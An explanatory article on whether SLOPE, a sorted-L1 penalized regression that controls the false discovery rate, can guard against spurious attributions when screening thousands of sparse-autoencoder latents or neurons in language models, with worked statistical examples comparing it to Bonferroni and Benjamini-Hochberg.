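# Screening interpretability features with SLOPE: does it guard against spurious feature attributions?

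## Why screening thousands of features produces false findings

SLOPE (Sorted L-One Penalized Estimation) is a statistical method for picking the few variables that matter from a very large number of candidates while limiting the share of wrong picks. Its inventors had genetics in mind, where a researcher may have measured far more genetic variants than there are patients. Researchers who study the insides of AI language models face a similar problem. They can record thousands or millions of internal variables while a model runs, and they want to know which are involved in a given behaviour, such as flattering the user or recognising a hostile film review. A claim that a particular variable, or feature, is involved in a behaviour is called a feature attribution. (The same phrase often refers to methods that score the words or pixels of an input, which are a different subject.) Nobody seems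 to have published an application of SLOPE to a language model's features, so the evidence for or against it has to come from theory, simulation, genetics and trials of related procedures.

### Neurons, directions and latents

A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the network recomputes. The smallest internal variable one can examine is a neuron, a single unit with a single activation. Neurons are hard to study because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) mentions one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

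The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats a feature as a direction in activation space, which is a pattern across many neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so a network with more features than that must let some overlap. The small networks trained in that paper arranged their features in regular shapes, including a triangle. In the triangle, the three directions are 120 degrees apart and have pairwise cosines of −0.5, so activating one feature at strength 1 shifts the reading along each of the other two by −0.5. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a nonlinear readout can suppress most of this interference when features are rarely active. The interference is still a problem for screening, since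 a reading along one direction may track a behaviour only because of what a neighbouring direction represents.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull the overlapping features apart. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few active units from a large dictionary. The units are its latents. In the basic version that Shu and colleagues set out, the encoder turns an activation vector $z$ into latent activations $h$, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation $\hat z$:

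$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(zW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat z = hW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each latent has an activation on every input, usually zero, and a decoder direction, its row of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises $\lVert z-\hat z\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert h\rVert_1$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activations. A higher $\alpha$ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The same kind of claim can be made about neurons, directions and latents, and "feature" refers to any of them.

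### A typical screen

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used Pythia-70M, a small open language model; an SAE with 32,768 latents, attached to one of its layers; and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. To screen latents with materials like these, a researcher usually runs the model on every sentence and records the latents' activations in a table with one row per sentence and one column per latent. The researcher then scores each column against the labels and reports the columns with the highest scores. The score may be a correlation, a difference between mean activations on positive and negative sentences, or the result of a separate statistical test for each latent. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, describe these as the ways practitioners find features. Practitioners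 then amplify a high-scoring latent to promote a concept or switch it off to suppress an answer, so a false finding from the screen carries over into later work.

Suppose none of the 32,768 latents is associated with sentiment. Testing a latent gives a p-value, the probability that a latent with no association would score at least as extremely as this one did. Each latent then has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, so the expected number below 0.05 is 0.05 × 32,768, or about 1,638, whether or not the latents are correlated with each other. If they are independent, the actual count will be within about 80 of that number about 95% of the time.

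Looking only at the top-ranked features does not help much. The smallest of 32,768 independent p-values will typically be near 1 in 32,768. With 4,096 sentences, that corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.065, which might make a careful researcher suspicious. With 300 sentences it corresponds to about 0.24, and with 100 to about 0.40, which many people would take for a real finding.

In a famous 2009 neuroscience study, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and found voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain, that significantly predicted the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) presents this study as a warning to interpretability research and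 adds a similar result from a language model with random weights.

Enkhbayar criticizes choosing latents that look interpretable, setting arbitrary thresholds on activation strength, and reporting correlations without correcting for the number of comparisons, all of which can lead to the same outcome. The number of comparisons has to include every feature whose score the researcher consulted. Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active latents before testing and did not use the sentiment labels to choose them, so 512 is a fair count. If they had been chosen for having the strongest correlation with sentiment, a correction for 512 tests would have left out the other 32,256 latents whose correlations had also been checked.

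### Counting the errors

The statistical vocabulary for this problem comes mostly from Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*. It starts from a table of outcomes. Call a feature null if the hypothesis under test, here that it has no association with the behaviour, is true. Suppose that 200 of the 32,768 latents are not null, that each of these has a test statistic centred four standard errors from zero, and that all the tests are independent. Selecting everything with p below 0.05 then gives, on average:

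| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null features | V = 1,628 | 30,940 | 32,568 |
| Associated features | S = 196 | 4 | 200 |
| All features | R = 1,824 | 30,944 | 32,768 |

The researcher sees only R, the length of the list. Four quantities describe how good the list is.

- The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, the share of null features among those selected, or zero if the list is empty. With these counts it is 89%.
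- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of the FDP over repetitions of the whole analysis on fresh data.
- The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that V is at least 1. Here it is practically certain.
- Power is the expected share of the non-null features that make the list, 98% in this example.

An FDR of 10% therefore describes a procedure's average performance, and fewer than nine in ten of the features on a particular list may be real. A procedure that returned an empty list nine times out of ten, and a list of 300 null features the tenth time, would have an FDR of 10%. Limiting the FDP in every analysis would be better, but Benjamini and Hochberg point out that this is impossible, because if all the features are null, selecting even one makes the FDP 100%.

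The FDR is never larger than the FWER, because the FDP is zero when there are no false selections and at most 1 when there are some. If every feature is null, the two are equal. Which one to control depends on how the list will be used. The FWER is the right choice when a single false selection would overturn the conclusion. One use Benjamini and Hochberg had in mind for the FDR was screening chemicals for drug development, where the aim is to find as many candidates as possible without too many false leads to follow up. Searching for latents to study further by intervention is similar.

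### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni method, controls the FWER. To keep the chance of any false selection at or below $\alpha$ with $m$ features, it selects only those with a p-value of at most $\alpha/m$. Each null feature then has at most an $\alpha/m$ chance of being selected. The chance of selecting at least one is no more than the sum of these chances, which is at most $\alpha$, whatever the correlations between features. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the cut-off for 32,768 latents is about 0.0000015. Such a strict cut-off reduces power, and the method would find about 42 of the 200 associated latents in the example.

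The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) controls the FDR instead, with a threshold that rises along the ranking. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$, choose a target level $q$, and find the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q.$$

Then select the features at ranks 1 to $k$. With five features and $q = 0.05$, it might go like this:

| Rank | p-value | BH threshold | At or below it? | BH selects |
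|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.03 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | no | no |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.05 | no | no |

The feature at rank 2 misses its threshold but is still selected, because rank 3 passes and the procedure selects every feature ranked above the last one that passes. An uncorrected cut-off of 0.05 would select four features, while Bonferroni's single threshold of 0.01 would select one.

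The rising threshold comes from limiting an estimate of the FDP. If the researcher selects every p-value up to some cut-off $a$, the expected number of false selections is at most $am$. Dividing this by the number actually selected gives a rough, cautious estimate of the FDP. In the table of outcomes above, that estimate is 0.05 × 32,768 / 1,824, or 90%, and the true figure is 89%. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their rule is equivalent to choosing the cut-off that selects the most features while keeping this estimate at or below $q$. For the 32,768 latents and $q = 0.10$, the cut-off is about 0.0005, and the rule selects about 154 latents, of which 139 are among the 200 associated ones and 15 are null.

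A medical example in their paper illustrates the gain with real data. A trial in 421 heart attack patients compared two treatments on 15 outcomes in one family of tests, and the p-value for mortality was 0.0095. Three outcomes met Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.0033, but mortality did not. BH at 5% selected four outcomes, including mortality, which had the fourth-smallest p-value and met the fourth threshold of 0.0133.

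### What correlation does to the guarantee

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Consider one null feature, and let $k$ be the number of entries the list will have if this feature is on it, which depends only on the other features' p-values. The feature makes the list if its p-value is at most $kq/m$, which for a null feature happens with probability $kq/m$. It then accounts for $1/k$ of the list, so its expected contribution to the FDP is $kq/m \times 1/k = q/m$ for any $k$. Adding up over the $m_0$ null features gives an FDR of $m_0q/m$, which is at most $q$. The calculation relies on independence when it assumes that the feature's own p-value carries no information about $k$, which may be false if the feature is correlated with others.

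Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (2001) that BH still keeps the FDR at or below $m_0q/m$ under one kind of correlation, called positive regression dependency on the null features. Roughly, this condition requires that learning that a null feature has a higher test statistic never makes it less likely that the statistics as a whole are high. For one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, the condition holds if no null feature's statistic is negatively correlated with any other statistic. The non-null features may be correlated among themselves in any way.

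Screens of model features may not meet this condition. A latent may fire more on positive reviews or more on negative ones, and both are of interest, so the tests are normally two-sided. For two-sided tests, Benjamini and Yekutieli needed a stronger assumption, and they left open how far the guarantee extends. Directions that overlap in superposition can also have negative correlations, like the three in the triangle. BH may still control the FDR in these cases, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and simulations have found the FDR under control in some settings where it does not hold. But a researcher who applies BH to thousands of latents usually relies on experience with the procedure, without a theorem that covers the case.

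The same paper offers a fallback that needs no assumption about dependence, which is to run BH with $q$ divided by $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/m$. For 32,768 tests that sum is about 10.97, so a target of 10% becomes a working level of about 0.9%. This Benjamini-Yekutieli correction is stricter than Bonferroni at the same nominal level for the first ten ranks and more lenient from the eleventh on. It loses much of BH's power to protect against correlation patterns that may never occur. In the running example, it would find roughly 80 of the 200 associated latents, with less than one false selection expected.

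Even where the guarantee holds, a single list can contain many false findings when features are correlated. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) ran BH at 5% on simulated data with 10,000 features and on real biological data with shuffled labels, so that every feature was null. BH correctly selected nothing in more than 95% of datasets, but in the rest it sometimes selected as many as 20% of all the features. With data on metabolites, small molecules whose levels are strongly correlated, it selected about 85% of roughly 65 features in the worst cases. This happens because when one feature in a correlated block matches the labels by chance, its neighbours match them too, and each additional small p-value loosens the threshold for the next.

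When features are correlated, a list of several hundred findings can be entirely false. In Kanduri and colleagues' comparison, the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction made large batches of false findings rarer and smaller, but it also missed more real effects than BH did. SAE latents may be more or less strongly correlated than metabolites, so their correlation has to be measured. Still, a long list of related latents does not by itself confirm that any of them are real findings.

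Statisticians have begun to treat this as a problem for their own field. In their review *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) observe that SAEs have produced tens of millions of candidate features and that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement. They worry about cherry-picking and call for multiple-testing frameworks to validate circuits, the groups of components that together produce a behaviour, "when screening thousands of neurons".

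Every rule described so far starts from p-values, which the usual screen computes by testing one feature at a time. A latent can pass such a test because it is correlated with another that matters. Weijie Su, who co-wrote the review, had earlier helped develop a method that considers the features together. The method, introduced in *SLOPE* (Bogdan, van den Berg and colleagues, 2015), fits one regression on all the features and gives the largest coefficient the largest penalty, the second largest the next, and so on. The penalties can follow BH's ranked thresholds, so the regression itself corrects for the number of candidates.

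## Deciding what counts as a false discovery

An FDR guarantee applies only to the null hypothesis being tested. It does not limit the share of selected features for which a different null hypothesis is true, and researchers who screen model features may have at least three null hypotheses in mind.

The marginal null is that the behaviour is statistically independent of a feature when one ignores all the other features. Correlations and per-latent tests address this one. The conditional null is that the feature carries no further information about the behaviour once the other measured features are known. In a regression on all the measured features, it usually amounts to a coefficient of zero. SLOPE addresses this null, under the linear model that Bogdan and colleagues assume,

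$$y = X\beta + z,$$

where $y$ is the behaviour on each prompt, $X$ is the design matrix (the table with one row per prompt and one column per feature), $\beta$ holds the coefficients and $z$ is random error. A false discovery is then a selected feature with $\beta_j = 0$.

The intervention null is that ablating, amplifying or replacing the feature does not change the model's output. To test it, a researcher must specify the intervention, because switching a latent off everywhere may have a different effect from adding its decoder direction at the last word. Setting a minimum effect size also helps, since few active latents will have an effect of exactly zero. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) separates these kinds of claims by classifying each latent as a candidate, a validated read-out or a causal feature.

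### A real association that adds nothing

Suppose feature A has a correlation of 0.2 with the behaviour. Feature B has a correlation of 0.6 with A and is related to the behaviour only through A, so B's correlation with the behaviour is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Over 4,096 prompts, this gives B a z-score of about 0.12 × √4096 = 7.7 and a p-value of roughly $10^{-14}$, which easily passes Bonferroni's cut-off even with 32,768 features. B should pass, because the correction removes only associations that chance could explain, and chance did not produce this one.

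Now put both features into one regression, with every variable scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Writing $r$ for the correlations,

$$\beta_A = \frac{r_{AY} - r_{AB}\,r_{BY}}{1 - r_{AB}^2} = \frac{0.2 - 0.6 \times 0.12}{0.64} = 0.2, \qquad \beta_B = \frac{0.12 - 0.6 \times 0.2}{0.64} = 0.$$

B is a true marginal discovery and a conditional null, so it counts as a correct selection when BH selects it from a list of correlations but as a false one when SLOPE selects it.

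Neither verdict is enough to predict what ablating B would do. If B is in an earlier layer and the model computes A from it, ablating B changes A and therefore the behaviour, even though B's coefficient is zero. If A and B are in the same layer and later layers use only A, ablating B doesn't affect the behaviour.

Features can also pass a conditional test and fail a marginal one. If B were uncorrelated with the behaviour and the other two correlations stayed the same, its coefficient would be −0.19. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) gives a more extreme case, with two independent coin flips and an outcome that occurs when exactly one of them is heads. Each coin is independent of the outcome, but together they determine it. Something similar could happen in film reviews with one feature for complimentary wording and another for negation, since "not bad" is praise and "not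 good" is criticism. SLOPE would miss this pair too, because both linear coefficients are zero unless the table includes a column for the product of the two features. Candès and colleagues prove that a feature's coefficient is zero exactly when the feature is conditionally independent of the outcome given the other features, if the regression model has the right form and no feature can be predicted perfectly from the others.

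### Should B count as an error?

Statisticians disagree about this. Miller and Breheny (2017), in *Marginal false discovery rate control for likelihood-based penalized regression models*, discuss the same pattern and add a variable C that is unrelated to everything. They prefer to count only variables like C as false discoveries, because it is often hard to tell whether A drives the outcome and B only correlates with A, or the reverse, and because a pure noise variable is almost always the worst one to select.

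Candès and colleagues reply to such arguments that marginal tests address the wrong question when features are correlated, and will report many features that have no influence on the outcome. Geneticists often say that a variant like B is still useful because it shows that an important variant lies nearby on the genome. Candès and colleagues accept this but point out that the finding then concerns a region, while the FDR is still calculated over single variants. Suppose a screen selects 20 latents, of which 16 are correlated neighbours of one relevant feature and four are noise. The FDP is 20% (4/20) if we count each latent separately and accept the neighbours as true discoveries, but 80% (4/5) if we count the 16 neighbours as one discovery.

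Published simulations in genetics follow both conventions. *Analyzing Genome-Wide Association Studies with an FDR Controlling Modification* accepts a detected variant as true if its correlation with a causal variant exceeds a threshold, and counts several detections near the same causal variant as one. *Selecting predictive biomarkers from genomic data* reports results under a strict definition that accepts only the exact causal variants. Readers need to know which rule each study used before comparing their error rates.

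For language models, the marginal null is good enough for finding a part of the dictionary worth studying. A feature attribution is a claim about a particular latent, so the conditional null is a closer fit. But the conditional null still concerns only information, so a researcher who says that the model uses the latent needs evidence against the intervention null.

### When the relevant feature is missing

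Suppose A is not in the table. B's coefficient is now 0.12, and its z-score is back to about 7.7.

| Feature | Correlation with behaviour | Coefficient, all three in table | Coefficient, A missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | none |
| B | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| C (noise) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither the model nor B has changed. In *Valid post-selection inference*, Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) stress that a coefficient's meaning depends on which other predictors the regression includes, unless the columns are orthogonal. They also note that if all the variables are jointly normal, every smaller linear model is correct in its own terms. In that case, the regression without A is valid and B is not null in it, so selecting B does not count against the FDR. The result is wrong only if someone reads it as a statement about the full set of features inside the model.

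Bogdan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the table contains all the relevant variables, which they call restrictive but a widely accepted starting point. In their genetic analysis, they kept only variants with pairwise correlations below 0.3, so they could not have kept both A and B. If they had kept B, A's association would have been attributed to it.

The assumption is harder to defend for SAE latents. Enkhbayar's method also tests the conditional null, but only relative to the 512 latents kept for testing, and any latent left out could have had the role of A. The method selected 129 latents, and Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the examined latents encode sentiment information and 75% represent noise or spurious correlations. The test does not support either half of this conclusion. Some of the 129 may be like B when A is left out of the test. The other 383 may include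 latents that carry sentiment information also found in other latents, and latents whose effects were too weak to detect.

Including the whole dictionary would not solve the problem, because an SAE does not capture everything in the activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the activation as $x = \text{decode}(a) + e$, where $a$ holds the latent activations and $e$ is the part the SAE does not reconstruct. A table of latents has no columns for $e$. This would matter little if $e$ were random noise, but Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the activation predicts between 15% and 72% of the variance in $e$, depending on the SAE. They interpret this as evidence of large linear subspaces that the SAE mostly fails to learn. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same passages as smaller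 ones.

The missing part can also vary with the prompt. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that reconstruction error is often larger on inputs unlike the training data. If a behaviour occurs mainly on unusual prompts, the table may be least complete on the prompts that matter most to the screen.

A feature can also be present but badly measured. Suppose the table contains a latent that has a correlation of 0.8 with A and is otherwise independent noise. Adjusting for this latent lowers B's coefficient only to 0.056, with a z-score of about 3.2. That might not be significant after correcting for thousands of tests, but with four times as many prompts the z-score doubles to 6.4, so collecting more data makes this kind of false attribution more likely.

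### When many answers fit equally well

So far, fixing the table has given each feature a definite coefficient, but this fails when the columns are linearly dependent. Bühlmann (2013), in *Statistical significance in high-dimensional linear models*, explains that with more features than observations, there are always different coefficient vectors that give the same predictions. The true coefficients are then not identifiable, because we could not tell these vectors apart even if we knew the distribution of $y$ exactly.

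More prompts may not help when the features are linear directions. Each reading is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so the number of linearly independent columns in the table (its rank) cannot exceed the layer's dimension. The Llama 3.1 8B layer in *At the Edge of Understanding* has 4,096 dimensions, and its SAE has 65,536 latents. If a researcher used the SAE's decoder directions as linear readings, at least 61,440 of the 65,536 columns would be redundant, however many prompts the table had.

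The triangle of three directions at 120 degrees is the smallest example. The directions add up to zero, so the readings satisfy $r_1 + r_2 + r_3 = 0$ on every prompt. Suppose the behaviour equals $r_1$. It also equals $-r_2 - r_3$, and the data cannot distinguish the two descriptions. Which features are null then depends on a convention:

- *Finite- and Large- Sample Inference for Model and Coefficients* (2022) defines the true model as the smallest one that gives the same fit, and assumes that there is only one. The coefficients are (1, 0, 0), and features 2 and 3 are null.
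- Bühlmann's starting point is the true coefficient vector projected onto the space spanned by the table's rows, for which he later makes a correction. Here the projection is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), so no feature is null.
- Under the definition of Candès and colleagues, a feature is null if the behaviour is independent of it given all the others. Any two readings determine the third, so all three features are null.

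SLOPE's penalty normally favours the sparse answer. Among the coefficient vectors that fit perfectly, (1, 0, 0) has the smallest penalty as long as the second and third penalties add up to more than the first.

Sparsity guarantees a unique answer with at most $k$ features only if every set of $2k$ columns is linearly independent. If two different vectors, each with at most $k$ nonzero entries, gave the same fit, their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries and would predict zero everywhere, which linear independence rules out. In the triangle any two columns are independent, so an answer with one feature is unique. But a behaviour equal to $r_1 - r_2$ also equals $2r_1 + r_3$ and $-2r_2 - r_3$, and these three answers use two features each and fit the data equally well. With noisy data, linear independence is not enough. The theory Bühlmann reviews requires a positive "restricted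 eigenvalue", which roughly means that no combination dominated by a few columns comes close to cancelling out.

The problem is less severe for SAE latents because they are not linear functions of the activations. When only feature 1 of the triangle is active, ReLU turns the readings 1, −0.5 and −0.5 into 1, 0 and 0. The three columns then no longer add up to zero and can be linearly independent, even though the activation space has only two dimensions. The rank still can't exceed the number of prompts, so 32,768 latents can be linearly independent only if there are at least 32,768 prompts and each latent is active on at least one of them.

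The remaining case is latents that are nearly duplicates. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger SAEs learned finer-grained versions of features found in smaller ones, a pattern known as feature splitting. Such latents may fire on similar text, though how strongly real latents correlate has to be measured. If two latents have a correlation of 0.99, each still has a well-defined coefficient, but estimating it as precisely as if they were uncorrelated takes about 50 times as many prompts.

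The columns also depend on how the SAE was trained. According to *Beyond SAEs* (2026), inconsistency between learned dictionaries raises the question of whether SAEs recover the true underlying features at all. A conditional null refers to the other columns, so retraining the SAE can change which hypotheses are true. The neutrino study used four SAEs trained from different random seeds and based its conclusions about the model only on structures that appeared repeatedly.

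### Choosing the outcome

The outcome $y$ needs to be chosen as carefully as the features. Enkhbayar's outcome is a human sentiment label, whose noise comes from disagreements between annotators and from anything about a sentence that affects the label but not the measured features. Switching off a latent cannot change a label that a person has already given, so a test of the intervention null needs a different outcome. A feature can also be associated with a label without reflecting anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 film-review sentences through a language model with random weights. Several principal components of its activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences. Multiple testing could partly explain the correlations, but the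 classifier's success suggests that even a random network preserves some information about its input words.

A second option is to sample the model's answers and record whether each one shows the behaviour, such as flattering the user. This outcome is at least a property of the model. Most of the noise comes from sampling, and some comes from grading the answers. For a yes-or-no behaviour with probability $p$ on a given prompt, the sampling variance is $p(1-p)$. The variance is 0.25 for a prompt that produces flattery half the time and 0.0475 for one that produces it 5% of the time, but the standard SLOPE model assumes it is the same for every prompt. Averaging $m$ answers per prompt divides the sampling variance by $m$. Repeated answers also help set SLOPE's penalties, which scale with the noise level. Berk and colleagues note that exact repetitions of a response give an estimate of the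 noise that does not depend on the regression model being correct. That estimate leaves out the error from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship.

The third option, which Guo and colleagues use, is the model's log-probability for a supplied answer, standardised within each task. They compare only prompts with the same task, answer and length. When they pooled prompts within a task, differences in answer and length typically accounted for most of a feature's regression coefficient.

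A log-probability has no sampling noise, because the same prompt gives the same value every time. The error term $z$ in the regression is therefore the combined effect of curvature, missing features and activations at other positions in the text. The FDR is defined over repetitions of the analysis, and each repetition has to use new prompts because rerunning the old ones would give the same result.

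SLOPE may tolerate some departure from its assumptions about errors. Bogdan and colleagues simulated genetic data with effects that their linear model left out, with errors from a heavier-tailed distribution, and with outliers in 1% of observations. In all three cases the FDR stayed very close to the target, though power fell somewhat. But the simulated variants were independent, so the unmodelled part of one variant's effect could not appear as an association with another variant. When latents are correlated, the unmodelled part of one latent's effect does appear as an association with another, as B took over A's association.

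## How SLOPE selects features: ranked penalties and the FDR theorem

SLOPE starts from the linear model of the previous section, with $n$ prompts and $p$ features. The fitted coefficients are the vector $b$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert y-Xb\rVert_2^2+\sum_{i=1}^{p}\lambda_i|b|_{(i)},\qquad \lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_p\ge 0.$$

The squared error measures how badly the coefficients predict the behaviour. In the penalty, $|b|_{(1)}$ is the largest coefficient in absolute value, $|b|_{(2)}$ is the second largest, and so on. The $\lambda_i$ form the penalty sequence. If the penalties are large enough, most coefficients are exactly zero. SLOPE selects the features with nonzero coefficients.

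The full penalty is the sorted L1 norm. Bogdan, van den Berg and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Estimation and Testing via the Sorted ℓ1 Norm*, illustrate the sorting with the coefficients (−2.1, −0.5, 3.2), whose penalty is $3.2\lambda_1+2.1\lambda_2+0.5\lambda_3$. They also prove that it is a norm. This makes the objective convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. Some older methods with a similar aim penalized each selected feature and lowered that penalty as more features entered, but they had to compare every possible subset of features, which is impractical beyond about 60 features.

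### One penalty or a ranked list

If all the penalties are equal, SLOPE becomes the lasso. The two are easiest to compare when the columns of $X$ are orthogonal, meaning that each has length 1 and that the products of any two columns' entries add up to zero over the prompts. The regression then reduces to one score per feature, the sum over prompts of the feature's value times the outcome. This score equals the true coefficient $\beta_j$ plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level. The lasso selects every feature whose score exceeds $\lambda$ in absolute value and estimates the feature's coefficient by moving the score towards zero by $\lambda$.

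Setting $\lambda=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the standard normal quantile function, gives the Bonferroni cut-off, with its usual loss of power. A much smaller fixed $\lambda$ would find more features but control neither the FWER nor the FDR.

Bogdan and colleagues use a different penalty for each rank:

$$\lambda_i=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{iq}{2p}\right).$$

The 2 is there because scores can be large in either direction. In *SLOPE Is Adaptive to Unknown Sparsity and Asymptotically Minimax*, Su and Candes (2015) note that a null score exceeds $\lambda_i$ in absolute value with probability $iq/p$. That is BH's threshold for the p-value at rank $i$, so the sequence is BH's list of thresholds converted from p-values to scores. With 10,000 features, $q=0.1$ and a noise level of 1, it looks like this:

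| Rank | Chance that a given null score exceeds the penalty | SLOPE penalty | Lasso penalty (Bonferroni, α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 4.417 | 4.417 |
| 2 | 0.00002 | 4.265 | 4.417 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 3.891 | 4.417 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 3.291 | 4.417 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 2.576 | 4.417 |

A feature with a true coefficient of 4 has about a 34% chance of scoring above 4.417 and a 76% chance of scoring above 3.291. If a behaviour involves a hundred features of that size, far more of them will be selected with the ranked penalties than with the single penalty.

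SLOPE penalises the largest coefficients most to limit the proportion of false selections. The adaptive lasso, a well-known variant of the lasso, does the opposite and reduces the penalty on coefficients that look large, to estimate them more accurately. If only one feature stands out, SLOPE needs a high cut-off, because the feature has to be distinguishable from the largest of 10,000 null scores and a mistake would make the whole list false. If 99 stronger features are already on the list, one more false selection adds about one percentage point to the FDP, so the cut-off can be lower.

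The drawback is that SLOPE shrinks large coefficients a great deal. Bogdan and colleagues therefore recommend using SLOPE only to select features, then estimating the selected features' coefficients by ordinary least squares.

*Sharp Trade-Offs in High-Dimensional Inference via 2-Level SLOPE* (2025) compares the lasso, which is SLOPE with one penalty level, to a version with two. In one high-dimensional setting, the lasso cannot find more than about 57% of the true features, while two levels are enough to exceed that limit. Su and Candes show that the BH sequence is also good for estimation. When few features matter, its worst-case squared error in the coefficients is close to the smallest that any method could achieve, and the researcher does not have to know in advance how many features matter. But a fit can have low total error in the coefficients and still select some null features with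 tiny coefficients.

### Sorting, subtracting and averaging

The basic fitting algorithm starts from a guess, such as all zeros, and repeats these steps with a step size $t$:

1. Compute the current prediction errors $y-Xb$, and move the coefficients in the direction that reduces them fastest, to $b+tX'(y-Xb)$.
2. Set the signs aside and sort the results from largest to smallest.
3. Subtract $t\lambda_1$ from the largest, $t\lambda_2$ from the second largest, and so on.
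4. Wherever the numbers now rise as one reads down the list, replace the rising stretch by its average. Continue until nothing rises.
5. Replace negative numbers by zero, then restore the signs and the original order.

When the columns are orthogonal, one pass with $t=1$, starting from all zeros, gives the exact answer because the first step produces the scores. Otherwise, the algorithm needs many passes because changing one coefficient alters the prediction errors used to compute the others.

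The averaging in step 4 distinguishes SLOPE from a simple list of cut-offs. The top feature gets the largest penalty, so if it was only slightly ahead before the subtraction, it can end up behind. The largest penalty would then be on a feature that no longer has the largest coefficient. Su and Candes describe the solution as the closest fit to the reduced scores that keeps the original order. When two numbers are in the wrong order, this fit ties them by setting both to their average.

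Some examples with the first two penalties from the table, 4.417 and 4.265, show how this compares with BH. In these examples, all the other scores are near zero. The BH procedure described earlier is the step-up version. A stricter step-down version starts with the largest score and stops at the first failure.

| Two largest scores | After subtraction | After averaging | Step-down BH | SLOPE | Step-up BH |
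|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.40, 4.30 | −0.017, 0.035 | 0.009, 0.009 | none | both | both |
| 4.30, 4.28 | −0.117, 0.015 | −0.051, −0.051 | none | none | both |
| 6.00, 5.90 | 1.583, 1.635 | 1.609, 1.609 | both | both | both |

In the top two rows, the larger score misses the first threshold and the smaller one passes the second. Step-down BH stops at the miss and selects neither feature, while step-up BH selects both. SLOPE selects both if the second score exceeds its penalty by more than the first falls short, or equivalently if the two scores add up to more than the sum of the two penalties, 8.682. In the top row, the scores of 4.40 and 4.30 add up to 8.70, so both features enter. In the second row, 4.30 and 4.28 add up to 8.58, so neither does.

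In their 2013 report, Bogdan and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. When the columns are orthogonal, SLOPE selects at least as many features as step-down BH and at most as many as step-up BH. They also cite earlier work that found that the two versions of BH agree in most problems. When they do, SLOPE selects the same features.

### Why some features get equal coefficients

In the last row of the table, the features have different scores but both get a coefficient of 1.609. If the scores had been 6.00 and 5.50, subtracting the penalties would have left 1.583 and 1.235, which are already in decreasing order, so the coefficients would have stayed different. Two neighbouring features get the same coefficient when the gap between their scores is smaller than the gap between their penalties. The penalty gap is 0.152 at the top of the list and only about 0.003 around rank 100. Equal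 coefficients are therefore not evidence that two features are equally involved in a behaviour.

Ties also appear when features are correlated, and this matters more for SAE latents. In the extreme case, two latents have identical activations. Suppose the best fit needs a total coefficient of $s$ on the pair. The lasso's penalty is $\lambda s$ however the total is divided, so it doesn't determine whether one latent or both are used. SLOPE multiplies the larger share by $\lambda_1$ and the smaller share by $\lambda_2$. The resulting penalty is smallest when the shares are equal, where it is $s(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/2$, so SLOPE selects both latents with a coefficient of $s/2$ each.

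The SLOPE package documentation presents this clustering as an advantage over the lasso, which has trouble with correlated predictors, and notes that larger steps between penalties produce more of it. Clustering helps someone who wants to find every member of a related group, but it has a drawback for feature attribution, because if the model uses only one of two near-identical latents, SLOPE is likely to select the other too.

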